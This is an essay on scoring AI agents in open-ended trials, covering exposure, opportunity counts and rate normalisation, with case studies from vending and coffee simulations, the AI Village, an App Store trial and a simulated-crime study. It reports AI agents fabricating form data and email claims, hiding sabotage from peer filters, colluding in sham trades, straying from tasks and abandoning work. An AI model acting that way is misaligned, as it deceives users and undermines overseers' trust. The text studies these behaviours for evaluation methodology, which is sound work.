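# Scoring AI systems on events that happen to occur rather than events that are scheduled

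## Scheduled tests and events that arise by chance

AI evaluation measures what artificial intelligence systems can do and how they behave, usually to compare them. In most evaluations, as in a school exam, the evaluator writes a set of items, gives every system the same items and counts the successes. These are scheduled items, test situations that the evaluator deliberately presents to every system. An open-ended trial is a long run in which the system chooses much of what it does and the evaluator does not fix the sequence of situations, so a system shows a given ability only if an occasion for it arises. Chance events are situations or behaviours that arise during a run without the evaluator having arranged them. Two systems in the same trial can meet quite different chance events, which makes it difficult to draw conclusions about the systems from their records.

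Such trials have become common partly because fixed benchmarks became too easy. *Transect* (2026), a paper on how to review very long test runs, says the shift happened because the leading systems have become hard to tell apart on those benchmarks. Evaluators have turned to AI agents, which plan, use software tools and act over many steps. They let the agents pursue a goal through millions and sometimes billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

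### The same shop under two kinds of test

Shops are a convenient example because evaluators have built several. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. It stocks the machine, sets prices, collects cash and deals with wholesalers, and each action moves the clock forward. Andon Labs, which created the test, later made the simulation harder. Epoch AI's page on the new version, *Vending-Bench 2*, lists adversarial suppliers, delayed or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In Project Vend, the AI developer Anthropic had its model Claude run a small real shop.

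An evaluator who wants to know how well agents cope when a supplier fails can easily schedule the failure. Every agent starts with the same stock, cash and list of other wholesalers, and on the tenth morning every agent gets the same email saying that the delivery will not come. The evaluator then checks which agents find a replacement before the shelves are empty. In an open-ended test, each agent picks its own suppliers and places its own orders for a year, and some deliveries fail without the evaluator arranging it. One agent may lose a delivery every week, while another that found a reliable wholesaler, by luck or by searching, may lose hardly any.

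A single simulation can contain both sorts of event. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents in charge of six firms in a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days and scored the agent that ran one of the two roasters. One scheduled event is a festival that quadruples consumer demand on days 40 to 53 of every run. Bad weather also cuts farm output for a week in every run, but its starting day varies between day 22 and day 30 with the random seed. Late shipments happen by chance, and how many an agent gets depends heavily on which farm it buys from. One farm delays 2% of its shipments, while the other produces more cheaply but delays 35%. The agents aren't told which is which. Over 40 orders, a roaster can expect about one late shipment if it buys only from the first farm and 14 if it buys only from the second.

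An opportunity is a situation in which the agent could have shown the behaviour that the evaluator is scoring. Here, each late shipment is an opportunity to recover from the delay. Exposure is how much chance an agent had to show the behaviour, measured in time, runs, conversations, miles or opportunities. The share taken is the fraction of its opportunities in which the agent showed the behaviour.

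### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

To recover from a late shipment, an agent must be able to spot the gap, find another seller and keep enough cash to pay. It must also be inclined to do so. The first requirement is capability, what a system can do when it tries, and the second is propensity, what it tends to do when free to choose. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence, which is possessing a capability, and performance, which is showing it successfully.

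Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, gave the distinction a mathematical form. In a standard model of capability, the probability of success on an item is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

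P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the item, and A is a scaling factor that sets the peak at 1. Too little or too much of the tendency leads to failure. A shopkeeper who is unwilling to drop suppliers stays with a wholesaler that never delivers, while one who is too willing drops a good wholesaler over a single late box. In one of the paper's own examples, a system is able to assign staff to tasks well but assigns them badly because of a bias about age or gender.

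With a scheduled test, the evaluator can tell the system to solve a problem and see whether it succeeds, which helps isolate capability. A missed opportunity in an open-ended trial is harder to interpret. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had agents run a simulated online store for 365 days. In one run, the model Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the store could not recover, and it then took no action in the store in 355 of its remaining 523 turns, although workable moves remained. If an evaluator counted the supplier problems left unanswered in that run, much of the count would reflect the agent's decision to give up rather than a lack of skill.

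### The chain behind a recorded event

Before a recovery reaches the evaluator's records, the agent has to be running, a supplier has to fail, the agent has to recover, and an observer or a program has to notice that it did. That last step is detection. On average, then:

expected records = running time × opportunities per unit of time × probability taken × probability noticed

The probability noticed applies only to recoveries that actually happened, just as the probability taken applies only to failures that the agent actually met.

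Suppose two agents each run a shop for 100 hours. Agent A meets 20 supplier failures and recovers from 12, and the observer notices 9 of those recoveries. Agent B meets 5 failures and recovers from 4, and the observer notices all 4.

| | Agent A | Agent B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 100 hours | 100 hours | 1 |
| Supplier failures per hour | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Share taken | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0.75 |
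| Share of recoveries noticed | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 0.75 |
| Recorded recoveries | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |

A has more than twice as many recorded successes as B, but it recovers less often when a supplier fails. Its lead comes entirely from meeting four times as many failures, which more than offsets its lower recovery rate and the smaller share of its recoveries that were noticed. An evaluator who knows about all 20 failures A met but only about the noticed recoveries gets another wrong figure, 9 out of 20, or 45%. If B had met as many failures as A, and the observer had noticed the same share of its recoveries as of A's, B's 80% recovery rate would have produced 12 expected records instead of four. That projection assumes B would handle A's failures as well as its own, and five failures are weak evidence for that.

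Selection bias is error that occurs when the cases that enter the data differ systematically from those that do not, and it can arise at every link. It can affect even running time, which seems the safest link because the evaluator controls it. A CoffeeBench run ends early if the scored firm goes bankrupt, and a MerchantBench store closes once its security deposit runs out, so agents that handle trouble badly may leave shorter records of it. Activity can also differ over equal calendar time. In the same simulated year, the operators in MerchantBench averaged from 660 to 8,311 tool calls.

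The number of opportunities varies even more. In the trial by Shi and colleagues, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working through a minimal control program, took 450 orders in the year, while three human participants averaged 9,442. The human stores also had the highest fines of any operator, 5,622 yuan against 245 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or 23 times the fines on 21 times the orders. But a smaller share of their orders went wrong, 12.5% against 14.4%, which placed them sixth-best of 18 operators. A ranking by total fines would mostly have penalised the human stores for taking more orders.

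Another party can also decide whether an event happens. In a separate experiment, Sugiura and colleagues gave both coffee roasters a revenue target, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run one and varied the model running the other. They looked for sham trades, in which each roaster buys the other's coffee at far above the market price and both therefore report higher sales. These trades took place in all three runs when another copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival, but in none when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. GPT-6 Astra proposed such a trade to Claude as well, but Claude declined, so a count of completed trades would miss the proposal.

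The share of opportunities an agent takes depends on how hard they are, so an agent can score well because its opportunities happened to be easy. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes a trained buying agent in simulated businesses where one supplier deteriorates. In one business, a different vendor offered one-day delivery on credit, and after day 21 the agent cut the failing supplier's share of its orders from 63.8% to 46.6%. In another, the reliable alternatives needed two days, and the failing supplier's share rose from 66.8% to 74.6%, even though the agent had recorded that supplier's cancellation rate of 15% to 20% in its notebooks. An evaluator who had seen only the easier business would have judged the agent good at switching suppliers.

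Recoveries that leave little trace are easy to miss, which also distorts the record. The headline score of Vending-Bench 2, for example, is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. It does not separately record supplier problems that an agent quietly solved.

### The same problem in the study of animals

Field biologists faced the same problems decades earlier. In *Observational Study of Behavior*, Altmann (1974), who studied baboons in Kenya, reviewed the ways researchers sample spontaneous behaviour and which questions each could answer. She pointed out that an everyday question can usually be read as several precise ones. "Are males more aggressive than females?" may mean whether males spend more of the day in aggression, start it more often or do more damage, or whether aggressive acts make up a larger proportion of their behaviour. Each version has its own estimand,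 the exact quantity that a score should estimate, and needs different data.

The most common method was ad libitum sampling, in which the observer writes down as much as possible, which in practice means whatever is easiest to notice. Altmann thought it could not justify the comparisons that people most often drew from it. Claiming that a female grooms more often than she threatens requires assuming that grooming is as noticeable as threats, and claiming that females groom more than males requires assuming an equal chance of recording either sex. If the notes contain more male aggression, it may only be because male aggression is easier to see. Comparisons between studies are also unreliable, since the biases probably differ from one study to the next. She reserved such notes for illustration, for finding ideas and for recording rare but significant events. The review *Sampling methods in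 behavior research* also concludes that ad libitum data are not valid for analysis but help in framing questions.

In focal-animal sampling, the observer picks one individual, follows it for a sample period, records every occurrence of the chosen behaviours and logs how long the animal was in view. The log lets the observer compare rates between individuals. The observer can also compare how long behaviours last, the proportion of time animals spend on an activity, and the order in which behaviours occur. Following the animal also takes the observer into situations that would otherwise go unwatched. Altmann rated the method poorly for studying synchrony across a group, since the observer loses detail about the other animals.

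Altmann also distinguished comparing rates from comparing conditional probabilities. "Males hit more often than do females" compares rates, so it needs equal or known observation times. The claim that males' aggressive acts more often involve hitting compares conditional probabilities, in this case the probability that a given aggressive act involves a hit. In the shop, recoveries per hour are a rate, and the share taken is a conditional probability. Comparing conditional probabilities doesn't require equal or known observation times, but Altmann noted that time may still matter for getting an unbiased sample of the acts in question.

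Jeanne Altmann and her husband Stuart found a midday peak in baboon social behaviour in their data. They suspected they had helped create it, because they were more likely to take a break when nothing interesting was happening. An evaluator who cuts dull runs short would produce the same kind of peak.

Two attempts to make up for missing observations bear directly on AI trials. Some researchers provoked fights between pairs of animals that they had seldom seen fight. Altmann accepted such data, under some assumptions, for determining which member of a pair usually wins, but not for determining who fights most, because the researchers had partly set the number of fights. Other researchers estimated how often each animal was visible and scaled up the counts for those they rarely saw. Altmann objected that the time an animal spends in view is a poor guide to how likely its behavior is to be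 recorded. A subordinate male might mount only when concealed, even if he is visible for as much of the day as the dominant male. A long chase brings both animals into the open, even if one is shy. An observer may also write down more about an animal because it seldom appears. In such cases, the corrected counts can be less accurate than the original ones.

An AI agent's complete log gives the evaluator roughly what focal sampling gave Altmann, provided that someone or something reads all of it. The log does not make the situations that different agents encountered any more alike.

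### Five views

When AI systems meet different events, or different numbers of them, evaluators can respond in five ways. First, they can report a chance event without ranking the systems, treating it as an existence proof, an observed case showing that a system can do something but not how often. This suits the hard-to-repeat runs that *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) discusses. Second, they can give every system the same running time and compare total counts, on the ground that finding or avoiding occasions is part of the performance. Third, they can score the share of opportunities each system took, as *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) does, and abstain from scoring a system that had fewer than five opportunities instead of giving it a zero. Fourth, they can use statistical adjustment to estimate how the systems would have compared had they met the same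 events. This depends on overlap, the condition that each system had some chance of meeting each kind of event. Fifth, they can stage the event again as a scheduled item for every system. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk about Andon Labs' real AI-run cafes, stores and radio stations, Petersson (2026) similarly proposed turning their operating histories into repeatable evaluations.

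## The view that chance events show what is possible but cannot rank systems

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues make the fullest case for reporting chance events without ranking the systems. They define an open-world evaluation as one that gives an agent a long, messy task, usually in the real world, and relies on people studying what the agent did rather than on an average score. They think such evaluations can show early on the most that agents can do, but concede that the evaluations "cannot cleanly rank models".

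### What a single success is good for

A benchmark needs many tasks because it estimates average performance. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can do something at all needs only one successful attempt, and can spend far more on it. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The result could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Repeating a test like that hundreds of times would cost millions of dollars.

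An evaluator who watches a single run can also remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. An agent may fail a benchmark task only because it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. In an open-world trial, a person can solve the puzzle and let the agent continue. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can also overstate agents' abilities, because developers can train on any task specified precisely enough to grade automatically.

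People who hold this view care about the upper limit of what AI systems can do mainly because it gives warning. What an agent can do today only at great expense and in favourable conditions may soon be cheap and common, and governments and companies need time to prepare.

They classify evaluations along five dimensions:

- Openness: whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms, or works in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the outside world.
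- Complexity and duration: whether the task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on each other.
- Number of tasks: whether there are few enough to inspect closely.
- Human intervention: whether people may step in when the agent hits an obstacle incidental to the ability under test.
- Method of evaluation: whether the findings come mainly from close study of the logs or from one aggregate score.

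No single dimension determines whether a project counts. Carlini's compiler project and Claude Plays Pokemon, in which Claude spent weeks on a children's video game, both ran in sandboxes. They still count because each was one long task, people could intervene in it, and they assessed it qualitatively.

### An agent publishes an iPhone app

In the first trial of their own series, CRUX, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork than the coding. The agent had to obtain signing certificates, put a privacy policy online, prepare screenshots, fill in Apple's compliance forms and deal with its reviewers. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a control program that let the model operate a Mac. The researchers first did two dry runs that stopped short of submission.

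The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it 10 days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had decided. Partway through the wait, the agent, without prompting, delegated the checks to subagents and began keeping shorter memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

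People intervened five times. Only one intervention was avoidable, when the agent could not find login credentials it had already received. The other four were needed because Apple's rules or the team's own safeguards required a human, or because OpenClaw had crashed. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form, which the team discovered only when it studied the logs. Apple approved the app despite its faults, which included a sound switch that did nothing.

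The invented number is a chance event, since nobody set up the form as a test of honesty. It shows that this agent will sometimes fabricate information to get past a form, but not how often it does so or whether another model would have done the same. The instructions may have contributed, because the team had told the agent it would be judged on avoidable requests for help.

The successful submission gave the team good reason to warn Apple about spam, which they did four weeks before publishing, because a spammer doesn't need every submission to succeed and has to do the setup, about eight hours of work and $50, only once. A company choosing an agent to publish its apps would learn much less from one approval.

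Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge such limits. They run each trial only a few times, so one agent's results may vary more between runs than results differ between two agents. Other groups cannot reproduce a run exactly, and a best case is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go when the chance of success is low. Judging the output takes experts and time, and reviewers can miss things in logs that run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved alone. The internet also changes, so an agent that repeats the task a year later may find a solution online that an earlier agent had to work out.

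### The AI Village

The AI Village, run by the nonprofit AI Digest, puts many models into one such trial. From April to December 2025 it set 16 goals for 19 models from five developers. Each agent had a computer, internet access, email and a group chat with the others, and each goal lasted 20 to 80 hours. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a park. They also recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed, which lacked a control condition.

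In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, AI Village describes these results as "existence proofs of agent behavior, not controlled measurements". It also says that "Claude agents led on nearly every goal" and finds only two goals that other models clearly won. These were a debate competition, which OpenAI's o3 won, and a chess tournament, in which DeepSeek's model used the chess program Stockfish.

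The two statements can both be true if the second only describes what happened in the Village and doesn't imply that Claude models would lead elsewhere. But few readers will take it that way, and the agents did not compete under the same conditions. The project began with four agents running for two hours a day, and by the last months of the year it had ten running for four or five. A model that joined in October had missed the earlier goals. In the first months, human viewers could also write in the group chat, and they helped agents that got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which raised most of the $2,000, had that help, but models that joined after the chat closed to humans did not.

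Each model also ran as a single instance, whose memory carried over from goal to goal. During a contest to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded a series of interface errors in its memory and came to treat later misplaced clicks as system faults too. It spent most of two weeks failing to list a product. A fresh copy of the same model might have had the same trouble, or it might have opened its shop on the first day.

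The agents also affected each other's results. While they were organising the park event, o3 hallucinated a contact list of 93 people and the others believed it existed, so every agent lost more than eight hours. In a contest to win as many video games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating, and those that copied the choice scored higher than they would have alone. Kozobarich, an outside observer, likewise concludes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that many of the Village's failures arise from agents working as a group.

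The claim that Claude agents led still has some support. A lead across many different goals is less likely to be luck than a lead on one. The number of entrants doesn't explain it either, since OpenAI had eight models in the Village over the year and Anthropic had seven, although Google had only two. Some comparisons were also fairly close to a scheduled test, because two models pursued the same goal at the same time. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in the chess tournament while Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8, and it made 18 exhibits for a digital museum while the older model made 8.

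Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, reports that the team added a second copy of Opus 4.5 with different control software and noticed no major difference in competence over four months. This is an informal impression of one model, but it suggests that a Village agent's record reflects the model to some extent, and not only the individual instance.

Comparisons of honesty are less reliable. In late 2025, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of which contained false claims. GPT-5 sent 7 emails, some with similar fabrications, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent 7 truthful ones. Tekofsky writes in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that o3 sent none, "so we can't tell how truthful it would be". She still named Gemini the most honest agent so far, partly because of its emails. But she also reports that when the Claude agents promoted a puzzle game, most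 of them began to drift from the truth only after about 5 to 10 emails, which is about as many as Gemini sent in total.

At that time, the team had not noticed any case in which an agent stated in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lied. They then searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it intended to fabricate information and then did so, for example by reporting fake web addresses or actions it had never taken. Those 64 cases refute the idea that the agents' falsehoods were all honest mistakes. They are about one in 1,700 summaries, but that figure is not a rate of lying, because an agent clicking through a menu has little occasion to lie.

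### The Village in 2026

Two of the project's 2026 results show how misleading a ranking can be. In the first, 12 agents developed a computer game together. Each agent secretly rolled a die every day, and any that rolled a 1 became a saboteur and had to slip an egg reference into the game unnoticed. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded by hiding an egg in a visual shape, which the other agents' text filters could not catch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also succeeded, and four other models were caught.

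Tekofsky, in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, calls Opus 4.6 the "big winner", but she notes that "Agents didn't get equal chances to try". Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 never rolled the 1 that would have made them saboteurs, and both successful saboteurs needed a second turn. With a six-sided die, an agent has a 40% chance of never becoming a saboteur in five days and about a 20% chance of getting two or more turns. The result shows that two models could deceive the group, but it does not show whether GPT-5.2 could have.

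The second result comes from a charity fundraiser that repeated a goal from 2025. The agents were more capable this time but raised $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) rejects the conclusion that the 2025 models were better fundraisers ("Obviously not!"). In the repeat, fewer people were watching, viewers could no longer chat with the agents, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer a novelty.

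She is probably right, but she could not have concluded this from the totals alone. She bases her confidence on what the newer models did elsewhere and on the websites, quiz and promotional video they produced. The agents may also have caused some of the shortfall themselves. They had just spent a week on social networks for AI agents, and they aimed most of their appeals at other AIs, which were unlikely to donate.

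The Village's record as an early warning is also mixed. In August 2026 OpenAI published a report on an incident in which its research agents had organised themselves into teams and strayed from their assigned tasks. AI Village, which by then ran 27 agents built on 27 models, said it was less surprised than most people because its own agents had already chosen leaders, divided up work and drifted from their goals. It admitted that it had picked out the matching observations in hindsight.

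The Village team had not seen its agents resort to desperate strategies when faced with impossible tasks. Most of the OpenAI agents involved had apparently received such tasks. The team suspects that its own agents stayed calm because nobody rewarded or selected them for success. If so, their good behaviour in the Village was a poor guide to what agents would do under OpenAI's conditions.

### The logic of one success and none

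A single genuine success refutes the claim that a system cannot do something. A lack of successes does much less to refute the claim that it can, because the system may have had too few tries. Suppose a system succeeds with probability p each time and the tries are independent. It fails any one try with probability 1 − p and fails all n tries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

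| Success rate per try | Chance of at least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 4% | 34% | 98% |
| 18% | 86% | Nearly 100% |

If two identical systems each have a 2% success rate, and one tries 100 times and the other 10, there is a 71% chance that the first will succeed at least once and the second will not succeed at all. Even a system with a 4% success rate has only a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries. A system with a 2% success rate has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. To match that in 10 tries, a system would need a success rate of about 18%, roughly nine times as high.

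Giving both systems the same number of tries reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. If two identical systems each have a 2% chance of success per try and get 10 tries, there is a 30% chance that exactly one of them will succeed at least once.

Real attempts are seldom independent, particularly when agents keep memories. The successful saboteurs learned from their own and other agents' earlier attempts, so they were more likely to succeed on a second turn than on the first. Gemini's belief that its computer was faulty made its later attempts less likely to succeed. The formula also works only if the evaluator has correctly identified a success. In the Village's chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that had Stockfish choose their moves. Those games show that an agent can operate a chess program, but not that it can play chess well enough to win.

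A failure can still be informative if the evaluator knows why it happened. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Two rejections alone would prove little, because an agent that wrote an acceptable paper 30% of the time would fail twice in a row 49% of the time. But the logs made bad luck a less convincing explanation. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They left more than half of their model budget unspent, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats rather than running better experiments. When the team repeated one of the projects with a different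 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its own control software, nearly all the same weaknesses appeared. This is reasonable evidence that those agents had a real shortcoming, though it covers only two research questions, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

### Readers will rank anyway

An obvious objection is that people will rank systems even when asked not to. If one company's agent has published an app and a rival's has not, customers, investors and journalists will conclude that the first company is ahead. Even the Village's own team names winners, although it knows the limits of its data better than anyone.

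Kirgis and colleagues note that a company can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. If each paper had a 2% chance of acceptance, a company that submitted 100 would have an 87% chance of getting at least one accepted. Reviewing also depends heavily on luck. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated.

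Supporters of existence proofs can reply that developers should publish the effort behind a feat along with the feat itself. The team behind the AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes research papers, disclosed that it had entered three manuscripts for a workshop and that one had scored above the acceptance threshold. A reader who knows about the other two is less likely to overrate the success. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to report successes per dollar, or pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, when they can afford enough runs. If the attempts are independent, the table above shows pass@k, with k as the number of tries.

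Their six recommendations support the same aim:

1. State which ability the trial measures and what would follow from a success.
2. Allow people to help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they did.
3. Analyse the logs and publish them.
4. Monitor the agent during the run, for example with a second agent that flags anomalies.
5. Do dry runs first, to find faults in the setup.
6. Report the cost.

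The first might have prevented much of the argument over Carlini's compiler, which enthusiasts judged by how quickly it was built and critics judged against professional standards. The third lets outsiders look for attempts that the original team did not report. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* covers 31 agents, about 45 goals and roughly 1.14 million turns of computer use. It includes a dated list of changes to the agents' instructions, tools and memory, which AI Digest tells researchers to read before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time. AI Digest also warns them to check an agent's account of events against the screenshots.

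Reporting the number of attempts makes it harder to mistake persistence for skill, but it also lets readers calculate success rates and use them to rank systems. A ranking based on one attempt per system would be nearly worthless, but if each system had made hundreds, refusing to compare them would discard useful evidence. It can also be unclear what counts as an attempt in an open-ended trial. For example, o3 sent no outreach emails in the Village, which an evaluator could record either as no data on its honesty or as a failure to do the job.

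## The view that events should be counted over a fixed running time

An evaluator can avoid deciding what counts as an attempt by running every system for the same length of time and counting the events. An agent that sends no emails in a month then gets the same count of false emails, zero, as one that sends many honest emails. People who favour totals accept this because they want to know how many events occurred, not how each system would have behaved given other opportunities.

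The fullest example is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a study of crime in simulated towns by researchers at Emergence AI, a start-up that builds AI agents for businesses. The researchers put ten AI agents in each of five towns with the same rules and planned to run each town for 15 days.

### How the agents lived and what counted as a crime

Each town had more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library and a police station. Each also had the same ten residents, including an explorer, a conflict mediator and a resource strategist. Only the language models running them differed. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four.

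Each agent constantly lost energy and died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits, and every agent started with three. Agents could earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. They could also vote to remove an agent.

The rules forbade violence, theft and arson, but every agent had a tool for each. A thief took all the victim's credits, up to ten, and a fire closed a building for four hours. The instructions also gave agents a reason to break the rules, because they listed punching as a way to maintain influence, one of an agent's four needs. The same instructions said that physical violence was criminal.

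The crime count is the running total of successful punches, thefts and arsons by all the agents in a town, excluding failed attempts and threats. Akkil and colleagues chose cumulative counts over rates so that bursts and plateaus would stay visible. This works well on a graph because the curve is steep while crimes are frequent and flat once they stop.

Most readers learned only the final totals. Emergence AI's announcement, *Emergence World*, gives 683 crimes for the town run by Gemini 3 Flash, 352 for the mixed town, 183 for Grok 4.1 Fast, 2 for GPT-5-mini and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All ten agents survived in the Gemini and Claude towns, and three did in the mixed town. The Grok agents all died within about four days and the GPT-5-mini agents within seven. Angelo (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* that the Gemini agents "tallied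 the most crimes, a whopping 683".

### Days and agent-days

Gemini's crime total is 3.7 times Grok's, but the Gemini town ran for almost four times as long. Both towns averaged about 45 or 46 crimes a day.

Days are still a poor measure of exposure, because a town with two living agents has fewer potential criminals than a town with ten. Official statistics on real places divide by population for much the same reason. The Welsh Government's *Welsh Index of Multiple Deprivation (WIMD) 2025 technical report* gives violence as a rate per 100 people at risk, counting people who work in an area as well as those who live there. For the simulated towns, the equivalent denominator is the number of agent-days, where an agent-day is one agent alive for one day.

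| Town | Crimes | Running time | Crimes per day | Agent-days | Crimes per agent-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 15 days | 45.5 | 150 | 4.6 |
| Mixed models | 352 | 15 days | 23.5 | Under 150 | Over 2.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | About 4 days | About 46 | At most 40 | At least 4.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | At most 7 days | At least 0.3 | At most 70 | At least 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 15 days | 0 | 150 | 0 |

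Three rows give only limits because the exact figures depend on when each agent died. Akkil and colleagues promise logs of the runs, but the code repository for Emergence AI's *Emergence World* listed the record of tool calls as "Coming Soon".

Grok's crime rate per agent-day depends on when its agents died. If all ten lived for the full four days, their rate was about the same as Gemini's. If they died off steadily, they had about 20 agent-days in total and committed about nine crimes per agent-day, twice Gemini's rate. Emergence AI says crime in the mixed town levelled off after April 8, the eleventh day, when seven agents died. If all seven did die that day, the town had 122 agent-days and 2.9 crimes per agent-day.

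Early death explains little of GPT-5-mini's low crime total, although Gizmodo, a technology site, suggested that the total might be so low because everyone died. The agents committed two crimes in 70 agent-days. At that rate, ten agents living for all 15 days would commit about four. Even if the two crimes had occurred in only 35 agent-days, the projected total would be about nine.

All these averages don't show changes over time, and the close match between Gemini and Grok is partly a coincidence. Akkil and colleagues also had a language model check all 70,489 logged actions for violations. This classifier flags too much, because it includes failed attempts and agents' written mentions of earlier crimes, but it gives daily figures. Over the first four calendar dates, it flagged 315 actions in the Grok town and 131 in the Gemini town. Scaling each town's flags to its official total gives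 roughly 139 crimes for Grok and 88 for Gemini. The Gemini town apparently caught up because its crime rate rose later, after the Grok agents had died.

The classifier's flags for the Grok town fall on six calendar dates, so the run of "about four days" may have lasted closer to five. That would lower the town's average from 46 crimes a day to 37. For a run this short, rounding the running time can change the ranking.

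Counting per agent-day also changes the study's finding on dishonesty. Akkil and colleagues checked apparent lies against the towns' records and confirmed 18 in the Claude town, more than in any other, and 4 in the Grok town. In nearly all of the Claude cases, an agent begging for credits claimed to have none when it still had some. But the Claude town had 150 agent-days and the Grok town had at most 40, so the rates were 0.12 confirmed lies per agent-day for Claude and at least 0.10 for Grok. Claude's rate was therefore at most slightly higher than Grok's, and it was lower if the Grok town had fewer than 33 agent-days.

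### Death is not a gap in the record

If a server fault had erased the Grok town's log after day four, the agents would have gone on committing crimes unrecorded, and an evaluator could reasonably estimate the missing crimes from the recorded ones. In fact the agents were dead by day ten, so the evaluator knows they committed no crimes that day, although nobody would call that good behaviour.

Medical researchers meet the same difficulty when they count hospital admissions among patients who may die. They call death a terminal event, because it ends the series of repeated events. Two quantities help to keep the questions apart. The mean cumulative function is the average number of events per starting agent up to a given day, with agents adding nothing after they die. The rate among survivors is the number of events per living agent per day. If S(d) is the share of the original agents alive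 on day d, and r(d) is the rate among survivors that day, the mean cumulative function at day t is

M(t) = S(1)r(1) + S(2)r(2) + … + S(t)r(t)

Suppose two towns start with ten agents each. Nobody dies in town A. In town B, five agents die at the end of the first day and the other five at the end of the second.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A: agents alive | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 agent-days |
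| Town A: crimes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Town B: agents alive | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 agent-days |
| Town B: crimes | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

Both towns have 30 crimes, so M(3) is 3 crimes per starting agent in each. Living agents commit an average of 1 crime each per day in town A and 2 in town B. Someone who cleans up after the agents has the same number of crimes to deal with in both towns, but someone who meets a living agent is in more danger in town B.

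Suppose the log for town B lost the records of two of the five agents alive on day two, and the other three committed 6 crimes. The lost records are ordinary missing data, so the evaluator can multiply the rate of 2 crimes per living agent by the half of the population still alive and get the correct figure of 1 crime per starting agent for that day. Treating the dead agents as missing data too would assume that nobody died. It would credit all ten agents with 2 crimes a day for three days, for a total of 60 crimes, twice as many as happened.

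In Emergence World, the crimes that raised a town's crime count could also end the count early by causing deaths. A theft, for example, could leave the victim without the credits it needed to recharge. Agents that wiped each other out on the first day would finish with a very low crime count.

The rate among survivors can also mislead, because it falls if the worst offenders die first. In the mixed town, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes. The three survivors included both of the town's Claude agents, so Flora or Mira, or both, must have died. Crime would then have fallen even if no survivor had changed its behaviour. Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime levelled off because the behaviour had reached saturation or because the agents had developed some restraint, but the deaths may be enough to explain it.

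Evaluators can show readers both the cumulative curve and the number of agents alive each day. They can do the same for simulated shops that go bankrupt and close early.

### Crimes that provoke other crimes

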